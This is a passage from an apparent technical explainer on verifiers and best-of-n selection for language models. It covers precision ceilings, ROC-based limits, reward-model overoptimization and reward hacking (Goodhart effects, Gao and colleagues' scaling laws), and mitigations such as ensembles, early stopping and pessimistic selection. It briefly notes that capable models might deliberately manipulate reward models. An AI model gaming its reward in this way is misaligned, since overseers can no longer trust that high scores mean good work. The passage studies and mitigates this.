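| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% |

If returning a wrong program does as much harm as returning a right one does good, the system should stop after two attempts, because the third returns more wrong programs than right ones. If the harm is twice the benefit, one attempt is best. If the harm is more than about five times the benefit, the system should not try at all.

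For the Code Llama and Command models, the share of false acceptances rose more slowly than for the other models, and the best limit on attempts was much higher when wrong programs carried a small penalty. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. If a wrong answer is penalized no more than a missing one, no limit is needed, because more attempts never reduce the expected number of correct answers.

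### What happens when the threshold moves

So far the verifier has had fixed error rates. But many verifiers give a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which to accept. A higher threshold lowers both T and F. Plotting T against F for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from the bottom-left corner, where the verifier accepts nothing, to the top-right corner, where it accepts everything.

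The curve makes the likelihood ratio visible, since T/F is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the chosen point. Raising the threshold moves the point towards the origin, where that slope approaches the slope of the curve itself. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that this slope sets the accuracy in the limit of unlimited computation. If the slope at the origin is m, then

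limiting accuracy = mp/(mp + 1 − p)

This is the precision ceiling again, with m in place of T/F. If some threshold accepts a few correct answers and no wrong ones, the curve starts above the origin and the limit is 100%.

The table compares two verifiers for the generator with p = 0.3. Verifier A is the earlier one, which only accepts or rejects. Verifier B accepts the same shares of right and wrong answers, but marks some acceptances as strong. It strongly accepts half of all correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, so its slope at the origin is 10, while A's is 3. The table gives each verifier's success rate for rejection sampling with a given average number of draws and for best-of-n with exactly that number.

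| Draws | Rejection sampling, A | Rejection sampling, B | Best-of-n, A | Best-of-n, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 54% | 43% | 45% |
| 4 | 56% | 71% | 53% | 61% |
| 8 | 56% | 81% | 56% | 73% |
| Limit | 56% | 81% | 56% | 81% |

(Where no threshold gives exactly the right average, rejection sampling accepts a random share of the next grade down.)

Rejection sampling does better with the same average computation because it stops at the first accepted answer, which leaves more draws for the runs that need them. Dorner and colleagues prove that it is at least as good at equal computation when the ROC curve is concave, meaning that the curve's slope never increases from left to right. An answer with a higher score is then at least as likely to be correct as one with a lower score. The advantage shrinks as the computation budget grows, because both methods approach the same limit.

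However, a developer using rejection sampling can set the threshold but not the exact number of draws. The method is also hard to run in parallel, because each draw happens only if the verifier rejected the one before.

The table also shows why small experiments can mislead. With an average of two draws, rejection sampling gives identical results for A and B, but their limits are 25 points apart. Low-budget results depend on the top-right part of the ROC curve, where the verifier rejects only the worst candidates, while high-budget results depend on the part near the origin. Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy up to a given budget is generally consistent with a limit of either 0% or 100%. Even if the ROC curve is known to be concave, the data are usually consistent with both no further improvement and an eventual accuracy of 100%.

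Their experiments agree with the theorems. Qwen3-1.7B generated answers to GSM8K problems, and two larger models from the same family, with 4 and 32 billion parameters, scored them from 0 to 10. The two verifiers gave the same accuracy when there were few draws and differed only as the number of draws increased. On both GSM8K and MATH500, rejection sampling was more accurate than best-of-n with few draws and equally accurate with more. The theorems apply to one question at a time, so these results add evidence about whole benchmarks.

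The result means that developers can't extrapolate from success rates alone. A developer who has labelled candidates can estimate T and F directly and calculate the ceiling. Iyengar did this for a simulated verifier with 32 labelled samples per problem, and predicted success at up to 8,192 draws with an average error of 1.9 points. A power law fitted to the success rates was off by 7.6 points because it kept predicting growth after success had levelled off.

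### Returning the top score

Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring candidate instead of applying a threshold. As n grows, the winning score approaches the highest score the verifier gives, so the success rate approaches the share of correct answers among the candidates with the highest scores. For verifier B, these are the strong acceptances, 81% of which are correct.

This makes best-of-n sensitive to rare mistakes. Suppose that 2% of wrong answers have a stylistic quirk that earns them a perfect score, which no correct answer gets. With p = 0.3, these answers make up 1.4% of all candidates. A pool of ten contains at least one 13% of the time, and a pool of 100 contains at least one 76% of the time. Best-of-n returns a wrong answer whenever the pool contains one of these answers, so its success rate falls towards zero as the pool grows. If the system instead returned a random accepted candidate,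 and the verifier still accepted 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones overall, the ceiling on its success rate would stay at 56%.

When high scores are reliable, taking the highest-scoring candidate is better than choosing among accepted ones. Iyengar compared the two rules using Weaver, a score that combines many imperfect verifiers. On MATH-500, returning the candidate with the highest Weaver score was right 86% of the time with 4 draws and 93% with 64, while choosing among candidates that a judge had accepted gave about 81%. On GPQA, the highest Weaver score gave about 43%, compared with 46 to 49% for a single judge call. On SWE-bench Verified, with two or more attempts, the top score did better than every acceptance threshold Iyengar tried. These gains are compatible with the advantage of rejection sampling, which comes from drawing fewer candidates. Once a system has drawn a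 fixed pool, a reliable score is worth using to rank the candidates rather than only to accept or reject them.

The top of the score range is also hard to measure, because few candidates reach it. Iyengar's forecast of the success of top-score selection on SWE-bench was 5 points too high when it used the observed scores at the extremes, and 7 points too low when it replaced them with the tails of a normal distribution.

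Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat top-score selection as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of score follow normal distributions, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and wrong answers. With two draws, best-of-n beats a random pick if correct answers score higher on average. With very many draws, the kind with the larger spread wins, because the maximum of a large sample depends mostly on the spread. If correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the larger spread, success first rises and then falls towards zero. The best wrong score catches up with the best correct score at roughly

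n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

This number is extremely sensitive to the standard deviations of the scores. Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. The crossover comes at about 260 draws if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.3, but at about 270,000 if it is 1.2, which is far beyond most budgets. The formula gives the n at which the two maxima meet, but accuracy can peak at a somewhat different n.

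Yano and colleagues then scored Brown and colleagues' samples with six reward models, covering 2,878 combinations of problem and generator with 10,000 answers each. Correct answers had a higher average score, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, and this combination eventually makes best-of-n worse. Accuracy did fall as n grew in some of these settings. In those cases, a stopping rule based on the formula recovered some of the lost accuracy and drew fewer candidates. The rule estimates the two distributions from the scores, without labels.

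## When does selecting harder on a score make answers worse?

Best-of-n loses accuracy as n grows if some wrong answers score above every right one. Selecting harder can also lower quality when answers differ by degrees, as summaries and essays do. The score is then called a proxy reward, and the answer's true quality is called the gold reward. Overoptimization means selecting so hard on the proxy that the gold reward stalls or falls. Whether this happens depends less on how large the score's errors are than on which answers they favor.

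### Noise wastes draws but does no harm

Suppose again that quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, but the score equals quality plus independent normal noise with standard deviation τ. The correlation between score and quality is

ρ = σ/√(σ² + τ²)

Write Eₙ for the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. The winning score is on average Eₙ√(σ² + τ²) above the mean. Only a share ρ² of that lead comes from quality, and the rest is luck. Multiplying the two gives

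expected gain = ρσEₙ

| Correlation ρ | Share of score variance that is noise | Gain, n = 10 | Gain, n = 100 | Gain, n = 1,000 | Draws with a perfect score that match 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.54σ | 2.51σ | 3.24σ | 100 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 1.38σ | 2.26σ | 2.92σ | 51 |
| 0.71 | 50% | 1.09σ | 1.77σ | 2.29σ | 16 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.77σ | 1.25σ | 1.62σ | 6 |
| 0.2 | 96% | 0.31σ | 0.50σ | 0.65σ | fewer than 2 |

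Noise also inflates the winning answer's score. At ρ = 0.71, the highest-scoring of 100 answers scores 3.55σ above average, but its quality is only 1.77σ above average. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

When a score is a noisy measure of quality, the top-scoring of n answers tends to be worse than its score suggests, but it is still better on average than a random pick, and the gain keeps growing with n. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) call this shortfall regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. They prove that with normal noise, expected quality rises linearly with the score. If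 selecting harder makes answers worse, something other than this kind of noise must be responsible.

### Errors that reverse the gain

One possibility is that the score's error is usually zero but occasionally enormous. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a glitch, such as a stray string of symbols, that adds a bonus to its score regardless of quality. The bonuses vary widely and are far larger than any difference in quality. Selecting the top score from n answers then gives the full gain of σEₙ if none has a glitch, but otherwise picks the answer with the largest bonus, whose expected quality is only average. The expected gain is therefore 0.999ⁿ × σEₙ, which peaks near 2.3σ at about 130 draws and then falls toward zero.

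*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this for answers that score above a threshold, which is close to what best-of-n returns when n is large. An error in the score is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. If a heavy-tailed error is independent of quality and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back to the generator's average. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential, as a normal distribution's is, and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit as the threshold rises.

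If the error in a score is independent of the answer, it can eliminate the gain from selection, but it can't make the selected answers worse on average than unselected ones, because a better answer needs a smaller error in its favor to reach a given score. Selected answers can be worse only if the error depends on the answer.

Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. Among ordinary answers, longer ones may be better, so a reward model learns to give them higher scores. Best-of-n then picks unusually long answers, for which extra length no longer means better quality. This is extremal Goodhart, in which selection moves the answers outside the range where the score was accurate.

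Suppose, for example, that an answer's score is L, its length in standard deviations from the average, and its quality is L − 0.2L². Quality then peaks at L = 2.5. Fewer than one answer in 100 is that long, so ordinary training data would contain few examples of the decline in quality beyond that length. The table compares the three kinds of error, with gains in standard deviations of quality.

| Error in the score | Correlation with quality | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
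|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent normal noise | 0.71 | 1.09 | 1.77 | 2.29 | 2.72 |
| Rare glitches | near 0 | 1.52 | 2.27 | 1.19 | 0.00 |
| Length past the useful point | 0.96 | 1.15 | 1.36 | 1.27 | 1.03 |

A score's correlation with quality is a poor guide to how well it selects answers. The glitch-prone score has almost no correlation with quality, yet it is the best of the three at n = 10 and n = 100. The length score has a correlation of 0.96, but by 100 draws it has fallen behind the noisy score, which has a correlation of 0.71. After about five million draws, the length score would return answers worse than the generator's average.

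Kwa and colleagues also tested whether the errors of real reward models are light-tailed or heavy-tailed, using two open models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for a chatbot's answers were close to normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for random text. The larger model's scores for random text were harder to classify. The researchers then searched for strings with extremely high scores. A generator that returned the highest-scoring string they found 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats from its original distribution, as far as best-of-n moves with 1.7 million draws, but would raise its average score by less than 0.03. They could search only a tiny part of the possible strings, but the results suggest light tails.

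Since light-tailed, independent errors cannot cause a decline, Kwa and colleagues blame errors that depend on quality. They show that such errors need not be biased. In their example, quality is standard normal. The score is exact for answers more than one standard deviation from the average, and has normal errors with variance 4 for the rest. The average error is zero at every level of quality. Yet answers that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, and answers that score above 3 have an average of only 0.34, because most of them are middling answers with lucky scores. (The paper gives the limit for very high thresholds as 0. With these errors it is 1, since the best of the middling answers need the least luck, but that is still far from growing without limit.)

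### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring overoptimization with human judges would take a very large number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers, labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. A 1.2-billion-parameter generator then wrote answers to a wide range of instructions. For each proxy, the researchers selected the answer it scored highest and recorded the gold model's score for that answer.

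The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, which for large n is close to log n − 1, the best-of-n curves followed

gold gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, then ran a new experiment with up to 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is much stronger evidence than a good fit to data already collected.

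The two constants correspond to the two kinds of error above. For normally distributed quality, Eₙ is roughly 1.3d. If noise were the only problem, the gain would be linear in d, with α near 1.3ρσ and β equal to zero. A score that fails on unusual answers, like the one based on length, adds a loss that grows with the square of d. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart. They found that β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, and they interpret this as larger reward models being more robust.

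The peak is where the slope of the curve, α − 2βd, is zero. That gives d = α/2β and a maximum gain of α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gain, but it is the location of the peak.) Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25, with gains in standard deviations of the gold score:

| d | KL | Draws | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 nat | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 (peak) | 4 nats | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 nats | 22,000 | 0.75 |
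| 4 | 16 nats | 24 million | 0 |

Six draws do as well as 22,000, but the curve is flat near its peak, so moderately misjudging the number of draws reduces the gain only slightly. With 1,470 draws, ten times the best number, the gain would still be 0.94.

The curve averages many questions, and the results for a single question can look quite different. The researchers listed the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

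| Draws | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The top-scoring answer was right when selected from 10 draws but wrong when selected from 100. However, the gold model scored the pothole higher than the sponge, so its scores can be wrong too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up does not account for any difference between the labels and what people actually want.

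They also tested reinforcement learning, which trains the generator to produce high-scoring answers and can lead to the same problem, known there as reward hacking. The curve had a different form:

gold gain = d(α − β log d)

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n both to improve the answers and to overoptimize, so the same KL does not imply the same selection pressure for both methods. The methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first gained less gold score for the same proxy score, but it reached a higher peak gold score.

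Generator size made little difference to the point at which selection began to make answers worse in a comparison of models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gave better answers from the start and gained less from selection, but both peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This evidence is thin because it covers only two sizes. Gao and colleagues also considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the laws might break down for models that could.

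Overoptimization also occurs when the gold standard is an answer key rather than a model. A year earlier, Cobbe and colleagues had seen it on school mathematics problems. With their 6-billion-parameter verifier, the share of problems solved rose until they drew about 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. They suggested that a larger search is more likely to find wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

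### How much more training data helps

A better proxy should allow harder selection. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, however large the proxy was. Above that number, more data improved the results, but they found no simple rule for how much.

Aouad and colleagues derived and tested one in 2026, using their model of answers as independent normal draws. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different answers, and in this model it reveals nothing about any others. If a share p of these answers is relevant to a new prompt, the best a system can do is return the best of about 2pM answers. The gain is therefore at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)). Combining this with the earlier limit for a given KL yields

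gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

Real reward models generalise to answers they have not seen. The theoretical model represents this only loosely, through p, so the experiments are a real test of it. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label pairs of answers, then trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these labels. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold gain for any n up to 8,192.

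This peak gain grew roughly linearly with √log M. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, so there is hardly any difference in fit. With noise that changed about a third of the labels, log M fitted this proxy slightly better. The evidence for √log M comes from statistical tests on the two larger proxies with clean labels, which favored it over log M.

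Suppose a developer with 300,000 comparisons wants to add as much peak gain as came from going from 600 to 300,000. That would take 150 million comparisons if peak gain follows log M, or about 1.2 billion if it follows √log M. Either way, collecting more comparisons of the same kind is an inefficient way to raise the peak.

Aouad and colleagues also conclude that the KL budget should grow in line with log M. For best-of-n, this means raising the number of draws roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Drawing fewer gives up some of the gain the data could support, and drawing more risks overoptimizing.

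### Stopping at the peak

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of draws, which requires knowing where the peak is. Let r(u) be the average true quality of answers at percentile u of the proxy score. The winner's percentile has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the expected quality of the returned answer is

∫₀¹ r(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du

HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to estimate r(u), the average true score at proxy percentile u. It then solves for the number of draws, n, at which the expected true score of the answer with the highest proxy score stops rising. For example, suppose an answer at percentile u is correct with probability u, except that the top 5% are all wrong. The success rate is then 0.95ⁿ⁺¹ · n/(n + 1), which is 45% with one draw, peaks at 62% with four, and falls to 32% with 20.

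HedgeTune relies on the best-of-n curve having only one peak. Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but the theorem needs a further condition, such as r(u) itself turning at most once. A counterexample is a task where answers are correct only if they score between the 40th and 60th percentiles or in the top 1%. The success rate is 21% with one draw, 22% with two, 9% with eight and 63% with 100. A developer who stopped at the first peak would miss most of the available gain.

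Calibration also requires true scores, from people or from a model too expensive to run on every answer. The stopping rule of Yano and colleagues works without true scores, but it assumes that the scores follow normal distributions. A single limit for all prompts will also be too high for some and too low for others.

Stopping early prevents the decline but does not raise the peak. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, a KL penalty worked the same way. It made training settle earlier, but the gold score at any given KL was no better than without the penalty.

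### Combining several scores

Cobbe and colleagues were able to keep using large pools by taking a vote on the final answer among the highest-scoring solutions instead of returning the top one. This prevents a single wrong solution with an inflated score from deciding the result. Voting worked best among the top three to five of 100 solutions, and among about the top 30 of 3,200.

Developers can also combine several verifiers. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five proxies on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

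The rules can pick different answers when the proxies disagree. Suppose three proxies score one answer 7, 7 and 6, and another 10, 9 and 3. Averaging favors the second answer, by 7.3 to 6.7. Taking the lowest score favors the first, by 6 to 3. Subtracting half the variance from the average also favors the first, by 6.6 to 2.6.

Coste and colleagues tested the rules with up to 12,500 draws and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They also ran a version with a quarter of the training labels reversed, to imitate disagreement between human annotators. Neither the lowest score nor the variance penalty led to overoptimization in either version, but averaging did when some labels were reversed. At 12,500 draws, the ensembles improved on the average single proxy by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with the partly reversed ones.

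The noisy-score formula helps explain why averaging works only part of the time. If five proxies each have ρ = 0.71 and independent errors, averaging them cuts the noise variance to a fifth and raises ρ to 0.91. The gain from 100 draws rises from 1.77σ to 2.29σ, which a single proxy would need 1,000 draws to reach. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the proxies share, and a single extreme score can still dominate the average. Taking the lowest score or penalizing variance protects against the extreme score, but not against a shared error. Coste and colleagues' five proxies were trained on the same comparisons, so they could all have learned, for example, to score longer answers higher. These experiments show no decline up to 12,500 draws, but one could still appear with more draws or other reward models.

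### Selecting less greedily

Other methods keep a single proxy but don't always return the highest-scoring answer. Softened best-of-n picks candidate i with probability proportional to exp(λsᵢ), where sᵢ is its score. At λ = 0 it picks uniformly at random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n.

Aminian and colleagues show that softening changes which of the proxy's errors matter. Their limits on the loss of quality depend on a measure of the proxy's error that varies with λ. At λ = 0, this measure is the average squared error over the generator's answers. As λ grows, it approaches the largest squared error on any answer, however rare. In their theory and experiments, softening helped most when the proxy was poor.

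Khalaf and colleagues tested softening with a proxy that was correct except for the top 5% of 60,000 answers, which it ranked in the wrong order. With the best choice of λ, softened selection achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about 50 draws onwards. In another test, with trained proxies of 44 million parameters, tuning λ reached the peak reward and avoided the later decline. If the proxy was misleading throughout, the best λ was zero. As with early stopping, finding the right λ requires true scores.

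Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, offer a different rule with a formal guarantee. They begin with a limit on how far best-of-n can fall short of a chosen target, such as a system that returns only correct answers. Up to constants and a logarithm, with scores between 0 and 1, it is

shortfall ≤ C/n + √(n·ε²)

Here ε² is the proxy's mean squared error on the generator's ordinary answers. C measures how much more often the target gives its answers than the generator does by default. If the generator is right with probability p and the target returns only the generator's correct answers, C is 1/p. The first term is the risk that the pool contains no good answer, and it shrinks as n grows.

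The second term is the loss caused by errors in the score. Best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely as it was before, so the mean squared error on selected answers is at most n·ε². A typical error of 0.05 on ordinary answers could grow to as much as 0.1 with four draws and 0.5 with 100. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case the loss grows almost this fast. They also prove that even with the ideal n, the worst-case shortfall of best-of-n shrinks only as ε^(2/3), while that of the best possible method shrinks as ε.

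Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, works as follows:

1. Draw n candidates and score them.
2. Give each candidate a weight of max{0, (score − c)/β}, where β is a setting and the cut-off c makes the average weight equal to 1.
3. Draw candidates again and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight. Return the first one accepted, or an extra draw if the algorithm accepts none.

The weight rises linearly with the score, so no answer can become more than about 1/β times as likely as before, however many draws the system makes. With softened selection, a high score can raise an answer's probability exponentially.

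The four pencil solutions illustrate the effect. They scored 8, 9, 7 and 2 out of ten, and only A is correct. The table gives the chance of returning each solution if all four are equally common. For the pessimistic rule, the scores are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | A (correct) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Highest score | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softened, λ = 0.5 | 30% | 50% | 18% | 2% |
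| Pessimistic, β = 0.45 | 33% | 39% | 28% | 0% |

Both rules reduce the damage from B's inflated score. But they would also return A less often if A had the top score, so they make results worse when the proxy is reliable.

With β set to ε/√C and enough draws, the shortfall of Huang and colleagues' algorithm is at most a constant times ε√C. They prove that no method can improve on this worst-case bound by more than a constant factor. For any fixed β, performance may still fall from an unusually good level as n grows, but the shortfall has an upper limit that does not depend on n.

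The guarantee assumes that true and proxy rewards both lie in a known range, that the proxy's mean squared error is small on the generator's ordinary answers, and that good answers are not too rare. The ideal β depends on ε and C, which developers usually don't know, so they have to tune β.

Huang and colleagues compared their algorithm with best-of-8,192. They generated answers with Phi-3-Mini, a small model, and scored them with four reward models. The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over an unselected answer.

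| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-n made the GSM8K answers worse than no selection, and the pessimistic rule prevented the loss. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favors the pessimistic rule, since it used the best β for that rule but a fixed, very large n for best-of-n. The paper's theory predicts that a well-chosen n would close most of the gap on these benchmarks, because best-of-n with the right n is already close to optimal when answers are simply right or wrong.

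## On which tasks is checking easier than solving?

The calculations so far took the verifier's error rates as given, but those rates depend heavily on the task. A common argument for a separate verifier is that recognising a right answer takes less work than producing one. Researchers call this difference verification asymmetry. It is large for some puzzles and absent for other tasks, and even where it exists in principle, a language model may check badly.

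### The asymmetry in principle

A program can check a completed Sudoku by confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once and that the original clues are unchanged. Solving the puzzle can mean trying many combinations. Satisfiability problems are also easier to check than to solve. Each problem is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "A is true or B is false", and a solution is a set of values that meets all of them. Fifty variables allow about 10¹⁵ combinations, but checking one takes a single pass through the list.

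Complexity theory describes how the time needed to solve a problem or check a solution grows with the problem's size. The class P contains problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Satisfiability and Sudoku on grids of any size are among the hardest problems in NP. If P and NP differ, as computer scientists generally assume, no program can solve every case of either problem in polynomial time.

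Developers don't need to write a solver to use tasks that are easier to check than to solve. *RLVE* (2025), a collection of training tasks that programs can check, makes Sudoku puzzles by filling in a grid and hiding some of the cells. A short program then checks any solution against the rules.

A program can check a matrix product without recalculating it. To test whether AB = C for n × n matrices, it picks a random vector x of zeros and ones and compares A(Bx) with Cx. If C is wrong, the results differ at least half the time, so ten random vectors miss the error at most about once in a thousand cases. Each test needs about 3n² multiplications, compared with n³ for the full product. A language model that checks C by recomputing its entries still has to do the full calculation.

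Recalled facts offer even less. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Australia cannot work out whether "Canberra" is right by examining the answer.

A question with exactly one right answer can also be hard to check. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) links kinds of verifiable task to P and NP, but says the two are not formally equivalent, because a question can fully determine an answer that is intractable to compute.

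Checking a proof seems easier than finding one. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compares reasoning to finding a route through a network of deductions. The solver has to find a chain from the premises to the conclusion, while the checker only has to confirm that each link is valid. This advantage assumes that the checker judges each link reliably. If a model wrongly objects to 1% of valid steps, independently of one another, it will reject 26% of valid 30-step proofs.

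### Measuring the gap in language models

Lu and colleagues looked for these differences across nine benchmarks. Verifier gain was larger for Sudoku, satisfiability and two sets of school mathematics problems than for matrix products, commonsense questions and questions about science or social science. This mostly fits the theory. They also found that models checked answers more accurately on tasks they could solve more easily, so high checking accuracy alone is not evidence that checking is easier than solving.

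Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, defined a direct measure, the generation-verification gap. Suppose a generator f gives answer y to question x with probability f(y|x). A verifier scores the answer, and a function w turns the score into a weight of zero or more. The reweighted generator gives each answer a probability proportional to f(y|x) · w(score). If J is average quality over all questions, then

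gap = J(reweighted generator) − J(original generator)

In their illustration, a model answers one question five times and gets three answers right, an accuracy of 60%. It then judges its own answers and accepts three, two of which are right. Giving accepted answers a weight of 1 and rejected ones a weight of 0 raises accuracy to 66.7%, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points. For a single question, the gap equals verifier gain, but over a benchmark the gap counts every question equally.

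A generator that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also defined a relative gap. This is the gap on each question divided by the difference between a perfect score and the generator's average. In the example, the relative gap is 6.7/40, or about 17%.

They measured both quantities on seven model families from 2023 and 2024, including Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen-2, before any training to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. The researchers compared three ways of judging:

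- Multiple choice, where the score is the probability that the model assigns to the word "Correct".
- Written reasoning followed by a verdict or a score from 1 to 10.
- A knockout tournament between pairs of answers.

On mathematics problems, the relative gap rose steadily with the logarithm of pretraining compute when models reasoned before giving a score. Some other methods showed no such pattern. Multiple choice sometimes produced no gap, or a negative one, even in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The smallest models solved some of the problems but had no positive gap under almost every method. The absolute gap did not rise steadily with compute.

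The same model's verdicts can vary widely with the method of judging. For a Qwen-1.5 model with 7 billion parameters, the correlations between verdicts from three different prompts were only 0.18 to 0.39. A measured gap therefore depends on the prompt as well as on the model and the task.

The table shows two tasks outside mathematics. Natural Questions is a set of factual questions, and the Sudoku puzzles use 4 × 4 grids. Gaps are in percentage points.

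| Qwen-2 model | Natural Questions, accuracy | Natural Questions, gap | Sudoku, accuracy | Sudoku, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 6.5% | −0.1 | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

The largest model nearly tripled its accuracy on Sudoku by filtering its own answers, but the smaller models gained nothing. On factual questions, no model improved by as much as one point.

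Complexity theory cannot explain the Sudoku result, because there are only 288 valid 4 × 4 grids and a program could solve any of these puzzles by trying every grid. The result depended on whether a model could carry out a simple check of rows, columns and boxes. Song and colleagues suggest, as an after-the-fact explanation, that the training data contained many more examples of checking mathematics than of checking Sudoku.

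### Facts that a model half knows

Song and colleagues explained why checking is no easier than solving on factual tasks by arguing that a model either saw the relevant fact in training or did not, so judging an answer adds little. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested how models acquire facts and found an intermediate stage.

Researchers invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease, and wrote ten paraphrases of each. They then trained eight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on the paraphrases, using a smaller and a larger model from each of four families. After each pass through the data, they tested whether the models could supply the right answer, accept it when shown it, and reject a wrong one. The models never saw these question formats in training.

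All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. At one point in training, their verification was well above chance while their generation was still near zero. The gap usually closed with more training, although it persisted throughout for the smallest Phi-4 model. This suggests three levels of exposure to the facts: too little for either ability, enough for verification only, and enough for both.

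Further training can reopen the gap. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. When the researchers instead replaced the answers with new ones, the models produced the new answers but accepted both new and old, so a verifier like this would let outdated answers through.

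Davidson and colleagues couldn't control the training data of commercial models, so they used public records that varied in coverage: stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Older and less widely reported facts tended to fall in the first two regimes, and recent, well-covered ones in the third. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of right scores and 12% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 6.7. Longer reasoning made little difference to how well the model recalled or verified facts.

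These results contradict Song and colleagues' explanation but may still be consistent with their measurements. Davidson and colleagues mainly tested models on wrong answers that the researchers supplied, while Song and colleagues tested each model on its own. A model already gives its own mistakes a fairly high probability, so it may accept them more often.

If GPT 5.4's error rates held for its own answers, filtering would raise its accuracy on those games from 50% to 87%. If it accepted 60% of its own wrong scores instead of 12%, accuracy would rise only to 57%. The same study offers some evidence that plausible errors are harder to reject. When asked which song held a given chart position, models were more likely to accept a wrong song if it had held that position a week earlier or later than if it was a random song from the top ten.

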